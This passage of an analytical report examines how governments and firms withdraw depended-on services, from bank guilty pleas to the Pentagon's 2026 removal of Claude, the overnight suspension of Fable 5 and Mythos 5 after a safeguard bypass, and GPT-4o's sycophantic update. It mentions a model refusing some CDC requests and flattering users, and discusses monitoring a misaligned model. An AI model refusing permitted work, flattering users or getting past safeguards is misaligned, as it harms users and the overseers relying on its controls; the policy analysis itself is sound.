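The Justice Department soon began demanding guilty pleas from big banks. Japanese subsidiaries of UBS and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty in 2013, and Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas did so in 2014. Five major banks agreed to plead guilty over currency manipulation in 2015. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, had hidden transactions for sanctioned countries, chiefly Sudan. It paid almost $9 billion, more than four times what HSBC had paid, with about $4 billion going to federal prosecutors and the rest to regulators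 and local prosecutors. It remained in business, and no financial panic followed.

Regulators helped to make that possible. A conviction can disqualify a bank from managing American pension money or from using simplified procedures to issue securities, and federal agencies waived several such disqualifications for the banks that pleaded guilty. New York's regulator let BNP Paribas keep its state licence. It barred the bank for a year from clearing dollars for the parts of the business most involved in the crimes, but the ban began six months after the plea, so customers had time to make other arrangements. In 2012 the FSA had asked for similar coordination between the agencies before any guilty plea.

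How much a conviction harms a bank therefore depends heavily on what other authorities do next. A guilty plea might ruin a bank if each agency acts alone, but if the agencies agree in advance which permissions the bank will keep, the plea can amount to little more than a very large fine. Every waiver also makes the conviction less of a punishment. Garrett still saw some value in guilty pleas, since they give a bank a criminal record and can put it on probation under a court's supervision. But he noted that when UBS broke an earlier agreement, it paid a far smaller fine than the other banks in the currency cases.

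In October 2024 the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges. From 2014 to 2023 it failed to update its controls for known risks because executives prioritized keeping costs flat, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. One manager emailed another about a laundering scheme, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Fortune (2024) put the combined penalties at $3.1 billion and reported that TD was the first bank to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering.

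The form of the charge may have protected the bank's charter. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes the plea as a single count of conspiracy covering both Bank Secrecy Act failures and laundering. A count that broad rests on the general conspiracy statute. The Comptroller must begin proceedings to terminate a charter only after a conviction under one of two specific money-laundering sections, so the plea apparently avoided the mandatory hearing.

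The Comptroller also capped the bank's assets, a step that *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion* describes as rare and typically reserved for severe cases. Under a cap, customers can keep using their accounts and cards, but the bank can't expand, so its shareholders lose a little more each year the restriction lasts. An asset cap is probably the clearest example of a penalty that falls mainly on the owners and spares most of the people who depend on the service.

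### When a service can outlast the punishment

That kind of penalty works for a bank because most of a bank's business is harmless. HSBC could keep paying salaries and financing trade while it tried to block the small fraction of transfers that came from cartels. Russian gas was different because the payments for it were a large part of the harm. The nearest equivalent to an asset cap was the G7's price cap on Russian oil, which aimed to keep the oil flowing while reducing Moscow's revenue from it.

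It also helps if somebody else can take charge. A bank can replace its executives and keep its branches, computers and customers, and Rusal's smelters kept running after Deripaska gave up control. If the whole organisation is at fault, new managers may not be enough. The authorities then need a way to close it without stopping the payments that pass through it, which is the purpose of plans for winding up banks.

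Even where the service and the wrongdoing can be separated, someone has to check that they stay separate. The public knows a little about HSBC's monitor because the judge, John Gleeson, insisted on reports to the court. Several years into the agreement, the monitor found that compliance was still far from adequate and that staff in HSBC's American investment bank had resisted reform. HSBC disclosed that the monitor had also identified further possible financial crimes. The Justice Department could have revived the charges, but doing so would have posed the same danger to the economy that had deterred it in 2012, and HSBC presumably knew that. The agreement expired on schedule in December 2017, and HSBC's *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) announced that the bank had met all its commitments.

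A government could treat an AI developer much the same way, fining the company or changing its management while customers went on using its models. That would be a sensible response to a developer that had broken the law, but it would do little about a misaligned model. The new managers would inherit the same weights, which produce both the useful work and whatever behaviour people fear. The government would have to rely on restricting what the model could do and monitoring its work. Monitoring could be harder than it was at HSBC, where the monitor knew what money laundering looks like, because people watching a misaligned model might not know what to look for.

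## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude was then the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and American strikes on Iran began that weekend. The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude.

The case gives a rough idea of how long a government needs to remove an AI model it relies on. It is a poorer guide to what a government would do about a model it feared, because the dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not over any misbehaviour by the model.

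### The quarrel

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

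That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable to fight without human supervision, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Pentagon officials answered that the law already banned mass surveillance of Americans and that their own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so they saw no need to put either limit in a contract, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. They also thought arguing with a supplier over every borderline case would be unworkable.

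On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. That label shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, and the government usually reserves it for companies from hostile countries. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

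The next afternoon, Trump announced the ban in a social media post, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label about an hour later. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. The memo described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

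### What the military used Claude for

Claude had reached the classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud business. It became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence data together and helps officers find and choose targets. It was used mostly to find patterns in large volumes of intelligence reports and summarise the reports faster than human analysts could, according to a source familiar with its military role cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days.

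In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. But a summary can still influence which targets an officer looks at, and people had built their daily routines around Claude.

Officials knew that Claude was valuable and would be hard to replace. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities". One defence official admitted that disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. Almost two weeks before the ban, another official had said that any break with Anthropic would need "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic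 in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

### The order and its exemptions

Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products "immediately" but allowed six months for those, like the Pentagon, that already used them. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the removal on 6 March, though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates her memo to 5 March. Military units had to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline fell in the first days of September. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors the same 180 days to stop using the products on Pentagon work.

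Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations "where no viable alternative exists", and the unit asking for one had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. These exemptions were much narrower than Europe's for Russian gas in 2022.

But the six-month wind-down was itself a generous exemption, because no unit needed permission to keep using Claude during it. CBS News reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war against Iran. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

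Civilian agencies moved far faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. Within a week, Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems, Veterans Affairs had suspended it, and State Department officials had instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The health department was already shutting off access when it told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

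### The work of replacing a model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Almost all of the seven months was spent on other things.

The Pentagon first needed a replacement for Claude. A new model has to pass slow security reviews before the Pentagon can put it on a classified network. Kahn calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and says installing Microsoft Office there can take months. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban, and Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed one. But sources told Axios that xAI's model, Grok, was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*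 (2026).

Technicians then had to disconnect each integration people had built around Claude and reconnect it separately to the new model. An instruction that reliably got a good summary from Claude might get a poor one from the new model, so the heaviest users, who had the most customised workflows, had the most to redo.

Staff also had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model made. Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. After months with Claude, analysts knew which of its answers needed a second look. She worries that they would keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. If so, the weeks after a switch may be more dangerous than the weeks before, which is a reason to change models slowly in a system that helps choose targets.

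Hegseth's post barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and Axios reported that contractors would have to certify that they didn't use Claude in their workflows. Government lawyers later conceded that no law supported a ban that broad. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and that the designation then before it didn't stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for the Pentagon.

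By then many companies had acted on the broad version. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about staying. Rusal's customers had left just as quickly in 2018.

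Trade associations told the court that their members didn't know what to do about work in their products that Claude had already helped to produce. Unlike imported gas, which is used up, code written by a model may stay in a company's products for years after the company stops using the model. This hardly matters in a contract dispute, but if the model were misaligned, somebody would have to check the code.

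### When the use ended

On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Pentagon officials then confirmed to the BBC that they had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, as Ferreira (2026), *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*, reported in the Portuguese newspaper Observador on 5 October. But several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude at the beginning of October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Both accounts can be true if the military stopped using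 Claude only days before the Pentagon confirmed it. Use would then have ended in the first days of October, about a month late.

The accounts from the BBC's sources are harder to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven, unless the remaining Iran work ran on another system. Michael had reason to present the move as smooth, and nobody can question anonymous sources about exactly what they saw.

Michael also said the change had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. If that is roughly true, losing Claude did less harm than officials had feared in February, just as losing Russian gas hurt German industry less than its leaders had predicted. But Michael was defending his own policy. The models had also improved over those seven months, so the versions users liked in September might not have been available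 to replace Claude in March.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The rulings went opposite ways.

The San Francisco case concerned the designation made under a 2010 law about sabotage of military systems. Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on almost every claim. The law applies where "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. However, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so her rulings probably did little to slow Claude's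 removal. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against letting judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court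 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The judges were partly answering different questions. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a battle. Lin found that the company couldn't, because it has no access to a copy once the military has installed it. Katsas's worry was that a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse one at a terrible moment without anyone at Anthropic touching it. In a milder case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. At the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This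 was the closest the case came to a fear of the model itself. But the same concern would apply to any large language model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request and called the risk label "pretextual" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

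### Dependence or lack of fear

The seven months could reflect how much the Pentagon depended on Claude, or only that it wasn't afraid of Claude and so didn't hurry to remove it. A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose that removing a model today would cost 100, in any unit, and that each month of preparation halves the cost. Suppose also that each month of continued use brings an expected harm of *h*. Waiting *T* months before removing the model then costs

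100 × 2^(−*T*) + *h* × *T*.

This total is lowest at *T* = log₂(69.3/*h*), where one more month of preparation would save exactly as much as it risks. The best wait is about 6.1 months if *h* is 1 and 2.8 months if *h* is 10. If *h* is 70 or more, the model should be removed at once.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. If removal today would do 1,000 units of harm and each month of use risked 10, the best wait would again be 6.1 months. The length of a sensible wind-down depends on the ratio of the two, so a department could choose six months because it needs a model badly and fears it somewhat, or because it needs the model moderately and hardly fears it.

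The civilian agencies help to separate these explanations. Under the same presidential order, they cut Claude off in days. They can't have feared it more than the Pentagon did, since a sabotaged model could do far more damage in a targeting system than in a personnel office. The obvious difference is that they needed it less. Some may have hurried to show loyalty to the president. Blocking access to a chatbot is also easier than removing software built into Maven, but that difficulty is part of what dependence means. So dependence very likely lengthened the Pentagon's wind-down.

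It could do so only because officials weren't very frightened. Davies wrote of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" in the same memo that allowed 180 days, and the military kept using Claude in Iran for months afterwards. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software. Even the D.C. Circuit, which eventually sided with Hegseth, wrote in its April order that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

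The government partly answered this in court. Its lawyers stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Someone who believed that could reasonably keep an old copy, which the military had tested and which doesn't change, while refusing all new ones. The delay would then reflect a judgment that the danger lay in new versions. Lin replied that the Pentagon already decided when to install any new version, so even this fear didn't require it to act quickly.

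In terms of the threshold model, the Pentagon probably never believed *p* was high. Its seven months are therefore weak evidence of how long officials would tolerate a model they thought hostile. They are no evidence of how dependence affects the recognition of danger, because there was no hidden danger to recognise.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also did not prevent the cut-off, which suggests that needing a supplier does not reliably protect it. The Pentagon banned the only AI model it had for classified work over contract terms, on the eve of a war. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the six-month wind-down prevented most of the harm that would follow if he was wrong about how soon they would be ready. Germany had no such protection with Russian gas in March 2022. Pride may also have played a part, since both sides had been arguing in public for weeks.

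### How an emergency might differ

The Pentagon chose to install replacements before it removed Claude. In an emergency, it could switch Claude off first and work without it until the replacements were installed. The military and its contractors held the installed copies, so they didn't need Anthropic's permission to stop using them, and Homeland Security's leaders only had to order firewall blocks to cut off their staff. Anthropic suspended two of its own models overnight that June, which also suggests that a model can be switched off quickly.

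Senior officials can waive the rules that caused much of the remaining delay. They could approve a replacement in days if they accepted a higher risk of installing a flawed one. Analysts could go back to reading reports themselves, as they did until 2024, but they would get through far fewer. The Pentagon is also better placed than it was in February, because the military now has several models to fall back on. Michael called its sole reliance on one model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Having several would help less if the same doubt applied to all of them.

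Removing Claude could still be slow in an emergency that came during a war. If the military were working through a thousand potential targets a day, a commander could truthfully say that there was no substitute for Claude at that moment, which would meet the test for an exemption in Davies's memo almost word for word. The memo bases exemptions on how badly a unit needs the model, and leaves the same unit to write the plan for managing the risk of keeping it.

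## The overnight suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening, less than five hours after the order arrived. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

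Both were hosted models, which customers use over a network while the developer or a cloud company runs the servers. They had been out for three days, so hardly anyone depended on them yet.

### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such use. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations it trusted to use the model for defence.

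Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

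| Eastern Time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access |
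| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, while a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the written order rather than from the call. Anthropic missed the deadline in either version. If the official is right, the company also refused to withdraw Fable 5 until it was ordered to, so how quickly the shutdown happened depended on the government's willingness to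 use legal force.

### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). His order didn't tell Anthropic to shut anything down. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

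Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Many requests also come from software rather than from a person who has logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a request from an American firm's software may begin with an employee abroad.

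Even a very accurate check for foreign users would have left the company exposed. If a model had 100 million users and half were foreign, a check that caught 99.9% of the foreign users would still miss 50,000, and each could be a violation. Shutting the models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

The outside cloud platforms followed. Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5, and sessions already running began to fail, as The State of AI reported in *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Amazon normally retires models slowly. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date and promises a wind-down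 of at least six months.

### The evidence

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. Amazon's report had shown Fable 5 identifying several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

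Anthropic was judging its own product, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The case for the order rests more on the capabilities the safeguards were blocking than on what the researchers extracted. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic had described Fable 5 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had considered too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. If a minor bypass turns up within days, a worse one may follow. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export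 lawyer Loveless, sets out the cautious reading, in which the government stops access first and settles the technical argument afterwards.

Officials may also have had unpublished evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said it did not need. According to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The account also says officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it expanded access to Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. If so, the bypass may only have given officials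 an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

Dependence does not seem to have delayed recognition in this case. Amazon raised the alarm even though it had a large financial interest in Fable 5. Anthropic had the most to lose and took the most reassuring view of the evidence, as the theory would predict, but its tests suggest it may also have been right.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's new position novel. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to comply before disputing the law.

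### What customers lost

Customers lost the most capable public model for nearly three weeks, but Opus 4.8, another Claude model, stayed available as a fallback. Fable 5 had scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 45.7% for Opus 4.8. Most customers had been using Opus 4.8 or a rival model the week before, so they could go back to a setup they knew. Firms whose software automatically adopted the newest model had more to fix, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their contracts and regulatory duties before rerouting work.

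Some foreign institutions suffered a more serious loss. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A cut-off can therefore delay finding out whether the suspicion was justified, because it may stop independent testers from checking. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find holes in their own software lost a tool with no close public substitute.

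Legion LegalTech, a San Jose legal software company with some Canadian developers working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it also claimed a contractual right to Fable 5, which it described as integral to building and operating its platform.

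Legion did lose access, but the existential harm it claimed remains an allegation, and The Next Web's account of the complaint mentions no lost clients or revenue. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Legion had presumably run its platform on something else before that. Legion may still have had a grievance, because a small firm can suffer when better-connected rivals regain access first. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

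Foreign governments worried more about future orders than about this one. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said countries would be wrong to "just accept this" without diversifying, Asianet Newsable reported. European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They lost little in June, but they learned that a dispute they had no part in could end their access overnight.

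### Why the models came back so soon

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use it, including companies that run critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce than a nationality test. The letter did not cover Fable 5, which the public could not use until Lutnick lifted all the controls four days later.

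By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging work. Some users complained that the restored model was worse and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, computing power for joint research and faster warnings about bypasses. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's cloud customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July.

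The speed of the return might suggest that the government gave way to economic pressure, as it had over Rusal, and there is some evidence for this. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build, but they settled for a filter aimed mainly at one technique. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. They stressed how much businesses and public agencies relied on advanced AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

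But most of the economic pressure fell on Anthropic. Semafor noted that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when one of its key products isn't on the market. The forecaster FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion towards $720 billion after the controls ended, though its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The longer the models stayed suspended, the more reason the company had to accept the government's terms.

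In 2018 the Treasury secretary openly cited the harm to allies when he eased the sanctions on Rusal. Lutnick instead cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards. The order in which the models returned also fits a security concern, since vetted American organisations are less likely than unknown members of the public to misuse a powerful model. The order would fit dependence equally well if those organisations needed Mythos 5 most.

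Officials may have cared about obedience as much as security. One source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and fixed it or paused access. Another expected the episode to teach companies not to "screw with the White House". The outcome looks more like a settlement than a government retreat. Anthropic made a specific fix and accepted closer supervision, and the government dropped a demand that no developer could have met. The episode is therefore weak evidence that dependence on the models forced the government to give way.

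### If the models had been in use for a year

The suspension shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours on very little public evidence, but it leaves open whether a government would do so once people depended on the model.

A variation on the threshold model shows why time matters. Suppose a suspension lasts *T* days and costs customers *d* a day in poorer work, plus a one-off cost *k* for switching to another model and back. If the model is dangerous, the suspension prevents harm of *h* a day. With a probability *p* that it is dangerous, suspending it is the better choice when

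*p* > (*d* + *k*/*T*)/*h*.

In an example with invented numbers, *h* is 100 and *T* is 18. For a model three days old, *d* might be 1 and *k* close to zero, which gives a threshold of 1%. After firms have spent a year building the model into their products, *d* might be 5 and *k* 270, which raises the threshold to 20%. Officials with a 5% suspicion should therefore suspend the new model but not the old one.

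Officials also have reason to hesitate because suspending a year-old model would prevent less harm if attackers could turn to another that was nearly as good, and other models may catch up in that time. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer was about to let anyone download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated corporate network where a full break-in took 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

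After a year, the government would probably have started with exemptions and a wind-down period, as the Pentagon did in February. In June it made its first exemptions after two weeks, for institutions it trusted. But it might instead have issued the same abrupt order. Officials issued the June order about a day after Amazon's warning. At that speed they would have had little time to work out what a shutdown would cost, and they might have learned it only from the complaints that followed, as with Rusal.

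The government was also worried about people misusing the models, not about the models' own aims. Anthropic cut off its customers, but the order did not require it to delete anything, and its American employees could lawfully keep using both models. That makes sense if the threat is foreign hackers. But a misaligned model might be most dangerous inside the company using it to build the next one.

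## AI models kept in service after warning signs

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when the US government's order made it unavailable, whereas O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, considered models that people had come to rely on. They expected developers to become less willing to withdraw a model as customers built it into more of their products, because users would depend on it and a developer that withdrew its model early could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

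Two earlier AI systems were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone's work depended on them. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day in March 2016, after users taught it to post racist abuse. Meta removed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022, because it produced convincing nonsense.

O'Brien and colleagues also list steps short of a shutdown, such as blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, removing features or forbidding high-stakes uses. If they are right about dependence, developers will probably settle for these milder steps more often when problems appear in a popular model.

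### GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, long the main model in ChatGPT, once easily and once with great difficulty. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model praise almost anything users wrote, including plainly bad plans. Users noticed, and OpenAI began to roll back the update three days after releasing it.

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers. In this case the model's appeal delayed recognition of the problem by a few days, and nobody yet depended on the update.

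OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. It did this to simplify its product line, not in response to a danger. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying customers.

Undoing the April update was easy because it was days old, the previous version was ready to replace it, and the people complaining wanted it gone. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but they missed GPT-4o's manner and found GPT-5 a poor substitute. Sourbut had expected emotional attachment to make AI systems hard to unplug, and in this case it led OpenAI to reverse its decision to withdraw GPT-4o within about a day.

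Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits over harm to users followed in November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and kept the model available. It made milder corrections by adding parental controls and routing sensitive conversations to a more cautious model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the retirement.

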